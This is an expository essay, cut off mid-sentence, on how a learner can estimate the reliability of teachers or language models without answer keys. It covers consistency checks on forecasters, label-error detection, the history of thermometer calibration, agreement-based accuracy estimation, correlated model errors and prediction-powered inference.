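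The number of contradictions a learner finds depends on where it looks. When Fluri and colleagues searched for troublesome positions instead of choosing them at random, they found up to nine times as many of the larger discrepancies. A teacher may also look consistent because the questions are simple. GPT-3.5-turbo made relatively few contradictory decisions about bail, where only a handful of facts varied between cases. In 78 of 1,560 cases, it denied a suspect bail but granted it when the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse. They suggest that with so few facts, the model could apply simple rules, which would make its decisions mostly consistent but not necessarily correct.

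Later models still contradict themselves. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested models against ten logical rules, with a stricter threshold for violations that was roughly equivalent to giving an event and its negation a total probability of 110%. On questions from forecasting websites, OpenAI's o1-mini exceeded this threshold for 58% of negations and 56% of rewordings. It did better on the rule that an event can't be more likely than something it implies, failing 27% of the time.

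Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and measured the profit a gambler could guarantee by betting against a model's stated probabilities. One model gave a 40% chance that a stock's return would fall in one range, a 38.33% chance that it would fall in the next, and an 81.67% chance that it would fall in either, although the first two figures add up to only 78.33%. A gambler could buy bets on the separate ranges and sell a bet on the combined range. The payouts would cancel whatever happened, leaving the gambler with the difference in price. With a third of a unit staked on each bet, the guaranteed profit is about 0.011 units.

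Across the 15 models, the average guaranteed profit ranged from about 0.002 per unit staked for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Even GPT-OSS-120B became less coherent when the researchers added irrelevant remarks to the questions. For example, they added that the user's phone battery was at 70%, or that the user knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of 70%. Some of these remarks increased incoherence about tenfold.

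This suggests why linked questions can expose some systematic errors. Suppose a remark always pulls the model's answers towards 70%. Repeating the question with the same remark would produce the same distorted answer. But asking about an event and its negation could reveal the distortion, because both probabilities would move towards 70% and their total would exceed 100%. An error of any size that lowers one probability and raises the other by the same amount would still leave the total at 100%.

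### Are more consistent forecasters more accurate?

Once the outcomes of forecasts are known, researchers can test whether consistency predicted accuracy. They often measure accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster that always says 50% scores 0.25.

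Paleka and colleagues correlated the Brier scores of several language-model forecasters with how badly the forecasters violated each logical rule. A correlation of 1 would mean that inaccuracy rose with inconsistency along a straight line, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. The table shows some of the results for the betting-based measure of inconsistency.

| Rule | Questions from forecasting websites | Questions based on news articles |
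|---|---|---|
| The chance of A, times the chance of B given A, equals the chance of both | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The chance of both A and B is compatible with their separate chances | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Rewording doesn't change the answer | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| An event and its negation add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten rules together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The rule about conditional probabilities was informative on both sets of questions, but the negation rule was not. On the news questions, forecasters that broke the negation rule more tended to be slightly more accurate. Paleka and colleagues caution that they tested a limited set of forecasters, and that part of the relationship exists because stronger models are both more consistent and more accurate. They also left out forecasters that scored worse than 0.25.

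Andrews and Sarkar found a stronger relationship among their 15 models, with a correlation of 0.91 between the coherence and accuracy rankings. However, the models differed much less in accuracy than in coherence. Their Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The outcomes may also have been in some models' training data.

These results give a learner some reason to prefer the more consistent of two similar forecasters when it can't yet check either, but it can't infer from them how often that forecaster is wrong. The correlations also depend on information from outside the teacher's signals, because the researchers needed known outcomes to discover which rules were informative. The same rules may not work for other teachers or questions.

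A forecaster can be consistent without being accurate. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster that is certain every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent. One that answers 50% to every question passes the negation and rewording checks, even though it uses no information about the world.

### Does removing contradictions correct the errors?

A contradiction between a teacher's statements shows that at least one of them is wrong, but not which. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a forecaster that assigns a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The second chance can't be higher than the first, because every win by at least 5% is also a win by at least 1%. The smallest adjustment that removes the contradiction changes both forecasts to 45%. If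 the correct figures are 50% and 40%, this improves both forecasts. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already right and the adjustment makes it worse.

Attempts to make language models consistent have had mixed effects. Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to write the opposite of each question and answer both together. Strong violations of the negation rule fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but violations of the rewording rule rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Paleka and colleagues adjusted a forecaster's answers so that nobody could profit from contradictions between them. This made the forecaster more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment but didn't reliably improve its accuracy or its consistency on other rules.

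Yuan and colleagues tried several methods of making forecasts consistent, using a forecaster built from GPT-5.1 that could search for news. Changing its forecasts to the nearest consistent set eliminated every measured violation and improved the Brier score by 2.8%. Asking a language model to reconcile the forecasts, without training it for the task, also eliminated every violation but made the score 4% worse. Their own method improved the score by 9.3%, though it left some contradictions.

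That method used a smaller language model, which read the reasoning behind each forecast as well as the numbers. Without the reasoning, the improvement was only 2.7%. The researchers had also trained this model on earlier questions with known outcomes. The reasoning and the training therefore gave it information about which forecast to change that the contradictory numbers don't contain.

A teacher may easily give consistent answers when it sees all the linked questions at once. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B for all 14 probabilities about a stock in one query, its incoherence almost disappeared. Such a teacher can make its answers consistent even if they are wrong, so a learner that wants to expose errors should ask the questions separately.

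### Comparing an answer with the teacher's usual pattern

Contradictions are rare when a teacher labels each photograph once, but the learner can still check whether a label is unusual for that teacher. If the teacher calls hundreds of striped cats tigers and one very similar animal a cheetah, the cheetah label looks suspicious.

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller used this idea to look for mistakes in ten datasets used to evaluate AI models. Their method, introduced in *Confident Learning* (2019), trains a model on the labels and has it estimate the probability of every possible label for each item. To keep the model from repeating an item's label, they usually trained it on one part of a dataset and used it to assess another.

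The method uses these probabilities to estimate how often items of each true class receive each label. Like much of the work on noisy labels, it assumes that the error rates depend only on the true class. It then estimates the total number of errors and flags that many of the most suspicious items. An item is most suspicious when the model gives its label a very low probability and another label a very high one, for example 5% for the assigned label "cheetah" and 90% for "tiger".

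Northcutt and colleagues then showed each flagged item to five crowdworkers and counted its label as wrong if fewer than three supported it.

| Dataset | Flagged labels checked | Confirmed as wrong | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 15 | 15% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 275 | 54 | 20% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 5,440 | 2,916 | 54% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 1,310 | 725 | 55% |
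| QuickDraw (sketches) | 2,500 | 1,870 | 75% |
| AudioSet (sound recordings) | 307 | 275 | 90% |

Across all ten datasets, the workers confirmed an average of 51% of the flags. Some false alarms were correct labels on unusual items, such as a picture of an aeroplane taken from inside the cockpit. A confirmed flag did not always mean the model's alternative was right. A majority of workers chose the model's suggestion for 1,428 of the 2,916 confirmed errors in ImageNet. In the other cases, they couldn't agree, thought both labels applied, or thought neither did.

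Northcutt and colleagues estimate that at least 3.3% of the labels are wrong on average. This is a lower bound because the workers saw only flagged items. Later, *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) compared the method's flags on CIFAR-10 with the errors that humans recognise and found that they did not match well.

A model can miss a teacher's recurring errors because it learns what is normal from the same labels it is checking. If the teacher labels 90 of 100 similar leopard photographs "leopard" and ten "cheetah", the model will probably predict "leopard" and flag the ten mistakes. If the teacher labels all 100 "cheetah", the model has no inconsistency to flag. If the teacher labels 90 "cheetah" and ten "leopard", the model may flag the ten correct labels.

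A more capable model does not necessarily solve this problem. Northcutt and colleagues examined test items whose labels people had corrected. Larger image classifiers matched the original, incorrect labels more often than smaller ones did, and the corrected labels less often. The larger models had become better at reproducing the systematic mistakes. A learner that used such a model to find suspicious labels might therefore miss errors that a smaller model would flag.

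### Regnault's thermometers

Scientists once had to decide which thermometers to trust without knowing the true temperature. *How scientists made temperature measurable* (Granados Mateo, 2026) summarises this history from the philosopher Hasok Chang's book *Inventing Temperature* (2004). A thermometer shows temperature indirectly, for example through the expansion of mercury. To know which thermometer to trust, we need to know which substance expands evenly as it gets hotter, but testing that requires a thermometer we already trust.

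Scientists could mark 0°C and 100°C on any thermometer using freezing and boiling water, but this did not settle how to measure temperatures in between. When a mercury thermometer read 50°C, an alcohol thermometer read 44°C and a water thermometer 26°C, according to figures from *Inventing Temperature* in NYU's lecture slides on the book. Each could give steady readings, and the disagreement didn't show which one was right.

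In 1772, Jean-André De Luc mixed hot and cold water to test which liquid made the most accurate thermometer. He reasoned that equal amounts of water at 0°C and 100°C would produce a mixture at 50°C, so a correct thermometer should read 50°C in it. Of the liquids he tested, mercury came closest to the calculated values. But his calculation assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at every temperature. The chemist John Dalton disputed this assumption, and checking it would have required a thermometer already known to be accurate.

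Henri Victor Regnault, who published his results in 1847, used a test that needed fewer assumptions. He checked whether thermometers of the same type agreed when he varied details that should not matter, such as the kind of glass. When an air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer made of crystal read 360.5°C and one made of ordinary glass read 354°C, so at least one of the mercury thermometers was wrong. But air thermometers containing air at different densities agreed to within about 0.3°C up to about 340°C.

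Regnault could therefore reject mercury thermometers as a standard for high temperatures because their readings depended on the glass, but he had not shown that air thermometers were correct. Suppose the expansion of air makes every air thermometer read *g*(*t*) when the real temperature is *t*. The thermometers will agree with one another whatever *g* is. If they all read 200°C when the real temperature is 195°C, varying the density of the air won't reveal the error. Chang makes a similar point in discussing an earlier argument for gas thermometers, noting that a gas's volume could depend on temperature alone without increasing evenly with it.

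Even this modest test assumes what Chang calls the principle of single value, that a real physical property has no more than one definite value in a given situation. The negation check relies on a similar assumption, that every statement is either true or false and that its truth does not change between questions. A teacher reporting a mood or an unsettled preference can give two different answers without making a mistake.

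As the NYU slides point out, the test could also have been inconclusive if no type of thermometer had passed, or if several had passed but disagreed with one another. Regnault adopted the air thermometer for temperatures above 100°C, and experiments by James Joule and William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, further supported that choice. Thomson had defined an absolute temperature scale using the theory of heat, and *On a Practical Constant-Volume Air Thermometer* credits the experiments with establishing that Regnault's air thermometers agreed with it in practice.

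## What can several teachers reveal about one another?

Regnault's air thermometers could agree closely and still all be wrong in the same way. Agreement is stronger evidence of accuracy when teachers make their mistakes independently. If three teachers judge the same chemistry statements, a learner without an answer key can sometimes estimate each teacher's accuracy from how often they agree.

Conditional independence makes this possible. Once we know whether a statement is true, learning that one teacher got it wrong must not change the chance that another did too. Two chemists who studied different books and make mistakes at random might meet this condition, but two who studied the same faulty book would not.

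### Three independent teachers

The calculation is simplest if each teacher is equally accurate on truths and falsehoods. Write "true" as +1 and "false" as −1. A teacher's answer is then the correct answer multiplied by +1 if the teacher is right and by −1 if the teacher is wrong. The average of this multiplier is

*r* = 2 × accuracy − 1,

which is 1 for a perfect teacher, 0 for one who flips a coin and −1 for one who is always wrong.

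A learner can multiply two teachers' answers to the same statement. The product is +1 when they agree and −1 when they disagree, so the learner can observe it. The correct answer appears twice in the product and cancels out, because +1 and −1 both square to 1. This leaves the product of the two multipliers, which averages *r*<sub>1</sub>*r*<sub>2</sub> under conditional independence.

Suppose Teachers 1 and 2 agree on 74% of the statements, Teachers 1 and 3 on 66%, and Teachers 2 and 3 on 62%. Subtracting the disagreements from the agreements gives

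*r*<sub>1</sub>*r*<sub>2</sub> = 0.48, *r*<sub>1</sub>*r*<sub>3</sub> = 0.32, *r*<sub>2</sub>*r*<sub>3</sub> = 0.24.

Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives *r*<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup> = 0.64. If *r*<sub>1</sub> is 0.8, then *r*<sub>2</sub> is 0.6 and *r*<sub>3</sub> is 0.4, and the teachers' accuracies are 90%, 80% and 70%. The learner can then use the formula for *q* to find the share of statements that are true.

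The square root could also be −0.8, which gives accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% and swaps true and false throughout. The learner can rule out this solution by assuming only that one of the three teachers is right more often than wrong.

### When two of the teachers share mistakes

Suppose the accuracies are still 90%, 80% and 70%, but Teachers 1 and 2 studied the same book. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong on about 20 of every 1,000 statements. Because of the book, both are wrong on 50. They now agree on 80% of statements instead of 74%, so the average product of their answers is 0.60 instead of 0.48. The same calculation then gives the wrong accuracies.

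| | Real accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher 1 | 90% | 95% |
| Teacher 2 | 80% | 84% |
| Teacher 3 | 70% | 68% |

The learner overrates the two teachers who share mistakes and underrates the independent one. It cannot detect this error from the data, because it estimates three unknown accuracies from three agreement rates, and the solution fits those rates exactly.

A fourth teacher can help the learner detect shared mistakes. If all four are independent, *r*<sub>1</sub>*r*<sub>2</sub> times *r*<sub>3</sub>*r*<sub>4</sub> must equal *r*<sub>1</sub>*r*<sub>3</sub> times *r*<sub>2</sub>*r*<sub>4</sub>. Suppose Teacher 4 is independent of the others and right 75% of the time, so that *r*<sub>4</sub> = 0.5. The learner would observe 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12 for the first product and 0.32 × 0.30 = 0.096 for the second. It could conclude that some teachers share mistakes, but not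 whether they are Teachers 1 and 2 or Teachers 3 and 4, since shared mistakes in either pair could have raised the first product.

If every teacher studied the same book, adding more teachers doesn't help. Suppose the book is right about 80% of the statements, and Teachers 1, 2 and 3 repeat its answers 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, making their copying errors independently. They agree with one another as often as the independent teachers did, so the learner again estimates their accuracies at 90%, 80% and 70%. But these figures measure how faithfully the teachers repeat the book. Their real accuracies are 74%, 68% and 62%, because each teacher's *r* is multiplied by the book's *r* of 0.6. The learner has ranked the teachers correctly but overrated all of them, and the consistency test wouldn't reveal this, because a fourth teacher who studied the same book would pass it.

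### Different error rates for truths and falsehoods

Many teachers are lenient or strict, so a learner often has to estimate *a* and *b* separately. Each additional teacher adds two unknowns but doubles the number of possible answer patterns. This table compares what the learner can observe with what it has to find out, assuming the teachers are independent and each teacher's error rates are the same for every kind of statement.

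| Teachers | Kinds of statement | Separate frequencies observed | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 102 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 1 | 15 | 9 |

Having as many observations as unknowns doesn't guarantee a unique solution, but statisticians have proved that one exists in the most useful cases. The standard model, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, gives each teacher a separate set of error rates for every true category. They estimated these rates with the expectation-maximisation algorithm described earlier. Allman, Matias and Rhodes showed in 2009 that three conditionally independent teachers are enough to identify such a model, apart from the names of the categories, if each teacher can give at least as many different answers as there are categories. Their result has exceptions for special values of the error rates,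 such as when a teacher's answers don't depend on the true category.

Two teachers can be enough to identify their reliability if they judge two kinds of statement. Hui and Walter showed this in 1980 for two imperfect tests used in two populations with different rates of the condition being tested for. Hanada and Futami prove a version for two annotators. A computer model estimates the chance that each statement is true, and these scores divide the statements into a low-scoring and a high-scoring group. The annotators must be conditionally independent, have the same error rates in both groups and satisfy *a* < *b*. Both groups must contain some truths and some falsehoods, in different proportions, but the scores don't have to be accurate.

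The teacher in the earlier example, who says "true" to 80% of the acid statements and 30% of the polymer statements, could be perfect or could have *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.9. If a colleague says "true" to 60% of the acid statements and 35% of the polymer statements, these two possibilities imply different error rates for the colleague and different frequencies with which both say "true" to the same statement.

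| | If the teacher is perfect | If the teacher has *a* = 0.2, *b* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Acid statements that are true | 80% | 86% |
| Polymer statements that are true | 30% | 14% |
| Colleague's error rates | *a* = 0.2, *b* = 0.7 | *a* = 0.3, *b* = 0.65 |
| Acid statements both call true | 56% | 51% |
| Polymer statements both call true | 21% | 13.5% |

A learner that observes 56% and 21% can therefore reject the account on the right, and by Hanada and Futami's theorem it can reject every other imperfect teacher too. In a small sample, chance variation can make their formula return impossible error rates, so they also describe a method that searches only the possible rates for the best fit.

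But suppose the account on the right is correct and the two people's errors overlap. If the errors were independent, the two would jointly accept 6% of the falsehoods and 58.5% of the truths. If they instead jointly accept 14% of the falsehoods and 63% of the truths, the learner observes exactly 56% and 21%. It concludes that the teacher is perfect, although the teacher accepts a fifth of the falsehoods and rejects a tenth of the truths.

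The learner can at least check whether the groups differ enough, by comparing how often the teacher says "true" in each.

### Choosing among teachers who give numbers

Agreement among teachers reveals less when they estimate quantities than when they judge statements. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) study a machine-learning model, the student, that learns from a weighted average of several teachers' numerical answers. They ask what the student must know to choose the best weights. Their results apply to students whose predictions depend linearly on the answers they learn from, and they measure accuracy by squared error.

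The student's average squared error is

average of prediction<sup>2</sup> − 2 × average of (prediction × truth) + average of truth<sup>2</sup>.

The learner can calculate the first term, and the last term does not depend on the weights it chooses. The learner therefore only has to find the middle term, which measures how well the predictions follow the truth.

Suppose each teacher's answer is the true value multiplied by a constant, plus an error. The learner can multiply Teacher 1's answers by the predictions it would make after learning from Teacher 2, and average the products. It can then do the same with the predictions it would make after learning from Teacher 3. If Teacher 1's errors are unrelated to both sets of predictions, dividing the first average by the second gives the ratio of the middle terms for Teachers 2 and 3. Repeating this with each teacher in turn gives all the ratios,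 which is why the method needs at least three teachers.

The ratios don't determine a factor common to all the middle terms. Doubling every true value and halving every teacher's constant would leave the answers unchanged, although coding true/false answers as +1 and −1 rules this out for them. For example, if one student's predictions are always twice another's, both follow the same pattern, and the learner can't tell which are closer to the truth unless it knows how large the true values are. Li and Cai show that no amount of unlabelled data can determine this factor, although a set of checked answers can.

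Even this partial result requires that each teacher's errors be unrelated to what the student learns from the others. Independence among the teachers' errors doesn't guarantee this, and the student can't verify it without correct answers. Adding an amount to the true value and subtracting it from every teacher's error leaves every answer unchanged, so comparing the teachers can't reveal an error they share. In one of Li and Cai's examples, each of two teachers gives the same answers in two possible worlds, but the best weights for them are 5/8 and 3/8 in one world and 3/8 and 5/8 in the other.

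Even if the learner knew how accurate each teacher was, that would not be enough to choose between them. A student that can only fit straight lines will be mostly unaffected by a teacher's random wiggles around the correct line, but it will copy a wrong slope. In another of Li and Cai's examples, the teachers' average squared error is 5 in both cases, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

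### A jury of language models

In *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026) tested whether agreement alone could show which language models to trust. Most of their questions were multiple choice, which helps with the mirror-image problem. On four-option questions, two models that are always right always agree, while two that are always wrong agree only a third of the time if they spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. The learner can therefore tell the two cases apart.

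Three conditionally independent models are provably enough to determine the accuracy of every model in the group, as long as none of the three performs exactly at the level of guessing. The result holds even if all of them are worse than guessing. The proof requires evenly spread mistakes and at least three answer options. Its formula divides by the number of options minus two, so it doesn't work for true/false answers.

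The experiment used nine small models, with up to 3 billion parameters each, and 1,560 questions on general knowledge, science, everyday situations and arithmetic. The models' individual accuracies ranged from 24% to 75%. Each model answered every question eight times. The researchers split the questions in half ten different ways. Each time, they used the models' answers to one half to estimate each model's accuracy, without using the correct answers, and combined the models' answers to the other half.

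The estimates determined how much each model's answers counted. A model with estimated accuracy *π* on a question with *m* wrong options received the weight log(*πm*/(1 − *π*)). On a four-option question, the weight is 2.2 for a model that is right 75% of the time, 1.1 for one that is right 50% of the time, and zero for one that guesses. The weakest model had an estimated accuracy of 23%, so its support for an answer counted slightly against that answer.

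| Method | Uses correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, one answer per model | No | 63.0% |
| All eight answers per model, equal weights | No | 71.4% |
| Best single model | To choose the model | 75.0% |
| All eight answers, weights from correct answers | Yes | 76.2% |
| All eight answers, weights from agreement | No | 76.9% |

The weights based on agreement worked about as well as those based on correct answers. The 0.6-point difference could be due to chance, since its 95% interval, allowing for variation in the estimated weights, runs from −0.6 to 2.0. Most of the gain over the best single model came from the 120 arithmetic problems, where that model was weak and others were stronger. Combining the models made almost no difference on the science and everyday questions.

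Good weights don't require accurate estimates of reliability. Rozza and colleagues also tried two other ways of estimating accuracy from agreement on the multiple-choice questions. Both ranked the models almost correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.97, but overestimated every model's accuracy, by an average of 10 percentage points for one method and 14 for the other. We would expect this if the models shared mistakes, as teachers with the same book do. The jury's confidence was also much too high, averaging 99.1% for answers that were right 76.9% of the time.

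The experiment also shows that the account that best fits the answers can be badly wrong. When the researchers used only one answer per model, the best-fitting account they found gave the strongest models very low accuracies, and following it produced about 9% correct answers. The algorithm avoided this account when it started with every model's accuracy set at 60%, but not when it started at 30%. The starting value therefore served as an orientation assumption. With all eight answers per model, the sensible account was also the best-fitting one they found.

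Groups of three models were especially vulnerable. In 58 of 84 such groups, a version of the method that counted each model's eight answers as one piece of evidence collapsed to an average accuracy of 15.8%. On one of the ten divisions, the collapsed versions chose the most common answer on only 17% of questions, compared with 67% for those that did not collapse. A learner could use this difference as a warning if it assumes that the most common answer is often right.

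### How often do language models make the same mistakes?

Language models often give the same wrong answer, even when different companies built them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong option at random. In a larger set of 349 models, answering questions with up to ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. These results conflict with the assumption that mistakes are spread evenly across the wrong options.

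Even teachers who share no sources and have not influenced one another will make some of the same mistakes, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and two such teachers each answer 95% of the easy ones and 65% of the hard ones correctly. Each is right on 80% overall, so if all their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong on 4% of the questions. Instead, both are wrong on 6.25%.

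In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tried to separate difficulty from other causes. Nine models from seven companies read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The study took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. In the example above, a correlation of only 0.25 between Teachers 1 and 2 was enough to distort all three estimates.

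Kohli converts this correlation into a number of independent votes. If *k* judges have an average error correlation of *ρ*, they are worth about

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. Nine models with a correlation of 0.39 are therefore worth about 2.2, and adding any number of similar models could not raise this above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. The majority of the nine was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single model. A simulation with independent votes, which took account of each model's error rates and the difficulty of the questions, predicted about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, while independence would imply about 0.02%.

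Some of these mistakes may reflect ambiguous sentences, since people disagreed about many of them. But even when at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine models were worth only 2.7 independent votes. Kohli also tried Dawid and Skene's method, which was right 70.7% of the time, slightly less often than a simple majority vote. On a different reasoning task it did slightly better than the majority, by 89.5% to 88.7%, so correlated errors don't always make the method less accurate than voting, though they do undermine its estimates of reliability.

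Even the average correlation between models can understate how often they all fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 67 models all failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, while a statistical model based on pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. A learner comparing these models would find no difference in correctness on those 17 problems.

Choosing models from different companies seems to help less than one might expect. In Kohli's panel, the highest correlation, 0.60, was between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Rozza and colleagues found that models with different origins were about as likely to share a wrong answer as models from the same family. Kim and colleagues did find more overlap between models from the same company, but also that more accurate models had more similar errors, even after allowing for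 company and design.

More accurate models agree more often because they are both right more often. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time, for example, agree on at least 81% of questions. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) therefore measured how much more often two models agree than independent models of the same accuracy would, since only this excess suggests that they make similar mistakes. Across 130 models, the excess increased with ability. The pattern held for models from different developers, and question difficulty did not seem to explain much of it.

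*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) suggests that a learner may have to choose between accurate teachers and independent ones. When models judged which of two answers was better, the errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, while the errors of a leading model and a less accurate open-weight model had a correlation of only 0.07. The less accurate model could therefore provide more new information about a leading model's mistakes than another leading model would, despite making more mistakes itself.

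Forecasting errors show even higher correlations. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had correlations between 0.74 and 0.82. Surprising events may account for part of this, since they make every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. But human forecasters face surprises too, and the paper gives typical correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3 for them.

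Shared mistakes also distort the scores when one model marks another's answers. Kim and colleagues used individual models' answers as the answer key for the rest. The marking models overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own. They underestimated stronger models because they rejected correct answers that differed from their own. Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to theirs, even after controlling for accuracy.

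### Does one teacher count as several?

A learner with only one teacher could ask every question three times and treat the answers as if they came from three teachers. Suppose the teacher has a usual answer to each question and gives it 95% of the time, and 70% of these usual answers are right. Any two sets of answers then agree 90.5% of the time, which makes the average product 0.81 and the estimated accuracy 95%, although the teacher's real accuracy is 68%. The usual answers have the same effect as a shared book, so the method measures how consistently the teacher gives them.

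*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) provides evidence of this from questions that ask for rough estimates of quantities. Errors correlated at 0.73 to 0.91 between two answers from the same model, compared with 0.37 to 0.60 between answers from different models. Once the researchers subtracted each model's average answer to a question within a run, the remaining errors were almost uncorrelated. A model's repeated answers were therefore close to independent given its usual answer, although they were far from independent given the truth.

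Rewording the prompt can expose some of this shared error. Some models' runs used different versions of the prompt, and differences between runs accounted for up to 11% of the variance in errors in six models. Most of the error stayed the same from run to run, so rewording the questions would not have made one model as informative as several independent teachers.

Repeated answers can still be useful. In Rozza and colleagues' experiment, using all eight answers from each model raised the jury's accuracy from 72.3% to 76.9%. But counting them as eight separate pieces of evidence contributed to the jury's overconfidence. When the researchers counted each model's eight answers as one piece of evidence, average confidence fell from 99.1% to 91.7%, with almost no change in accuracy.

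### When does agreement between witnesses support the truth?

Philosophers have discussed a similar question about witnesses. In *An Analysis of Knowledge and Valuation* (1946), C. I. Lewis argued that when several rather unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story, their agreement can make it highly probable. He thought memories could support one another in the same way, provided each had some credibility to begin with.

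Suppose that one of 100 equally likely suspects committed a crime. Each witness names the culprit 20% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other 99 at random. If one witness names a suspect, the chance that he is guilty is 20%. If two independent witnesses name him, it rises to 86%, and if three do, to 99%. The chance rises because two witnesses both name the culprit 4% of the time but name the same innocent person only about 0.65% of the time.

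Erik Olsson, in *Against Coherence* (2005), argues that agreement supports the truth only if each report has some credibility on its own and the reports are at least partly independent. In the example, two matching reports from witnesses who choose names completely at random leave the chance of guilt at 1%, and a second report that simply repeats the first leaves it at 20%. Olsson also argues that even when both conditions hold, a more coherent set of reports is not always more likely to be true.

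A witness's credibility depends partly on which mistakes the witness makes. Suppose every suspect has one lookalike among the 100, and a witness who doesn't name the culprit always names the lookalike. Each witness is still right 20% of the time, and their errors are still independent once we know who did it. But two witnesses now agree on the lookalike 64% of the time and on the culprit only 4% of the time. If both name the same man, the chance he is guilty falls to about 6%, and each further witness who names him lowers it again.

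The witnesses name the same man in all of these cases. To tell the cases apart, an investigator would have to find out whether the witnesses had talked to each other, how well they could see, and whether anyone else in the area resembled him.

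## How far does a small set of checked answers reach?

A learner that can check some answers without the teacher no longer has to infer reliability from agreement alone. Suppose the learner picks 100 of the 10,000 chemistry statements at random and a laboratory tests them. The teacher's verdicts were consistent with both a perfect teacher and the lenient one, who accepts every truth and a fifth of the falsehoods. If half the statements are true, 10% of the lenient teacher's verdicts are wrong. The first 30 checks would then usually be enough to tell the two apart, because there is only a 4% chance that they would find no mistake by the lenient teacher.

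The checks also measure *a* and *b*. With the lenient teacher, we would expect the laboratory to find about 50 truths, all of which the teacher accepted, and 50 falsehoods, ten of which the teacher accepted. That gives *b* = 50/50 = 1 and *a* = 10/50 = 0.2. The learner doesn't need to assume orientation, because a teacher who is always wrong fails every check.

With these rates, the learner can correct the teacher's totals with *m* = (*q* − *a*)/(*b* − *a*). Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language models that grade answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) notes that published evaluations of this kind typically give a single score without indicating its uncertainty.

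The laboratory's results must not come from the teacher or its sources, because a teacher that had memorised a faulty textbook would pass every check against that textbook.

### What 100 checks can show

A teacher that makes no mistakes in 100 random checks may still have an error rate above zero. A teacher with error rate *e* passes all 100 with probability (1 − *e*)<sup>100</sup>, which falls to 5% when *e* is about 3%. The learner can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is at most about 3%. The rule of three approximates this upper limit by dividing 3 by the number of checks.

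| Random checks | Mistakes found | Highest error rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% |
| 100 | 1 | 4.7% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.3% |

This limit on the error rate hardly depends on how many verdicts remain unchecked, but a 3% error rate means 300 mistakes in 10,000 verdicts and 30,000 in a million. The checks also don't show which of the unchecked verdicts are wrong.

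The limits on *a* and *b* can be much looser than the limit on the overall error rate. Suppose that 90 of the 100 checked statements are true, ten are false, and the teacher judged them all correctly. The learner can be 95% confident that *b* is at least 97%, but *a* could be as high as 26%, because only ten of the checks involved false statements. The learner can't pick out the false statements in advance, but it can check a larger share of the statements that the teacher called false, as long as it allows for the different sampling rates when it calculates *a* and *b*.

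### Combining checked and unchecked verdicts

A learner that wants to know what share of the statements is true could use only the 100 laboratory results, or it could trust all 10,000 of the teacher's verdicts and get a precise answer that might be wrong. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to use both. The method takes the share of unchecked statements that the teacher calls true and subtracts the average amount by which the teacher overstated the truth in the checked sample. For the lenient teacher, the unchecked share is 60%. In the checked sample, the teacher says "true" 60 times when only 50 statements are true, so the correction is 10 points and the estimate is 50%.

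This method doesn't need to estimate *a* or *b*. It works however the error rates vary from question to question, because the learner needs only the average error, which it can estimate from a random sample. The method works for medians and regression coefficients as well as for shares and averages.

Angelopoulos and colleagues calculate the 95% interval for an average as the estimate plus or minus

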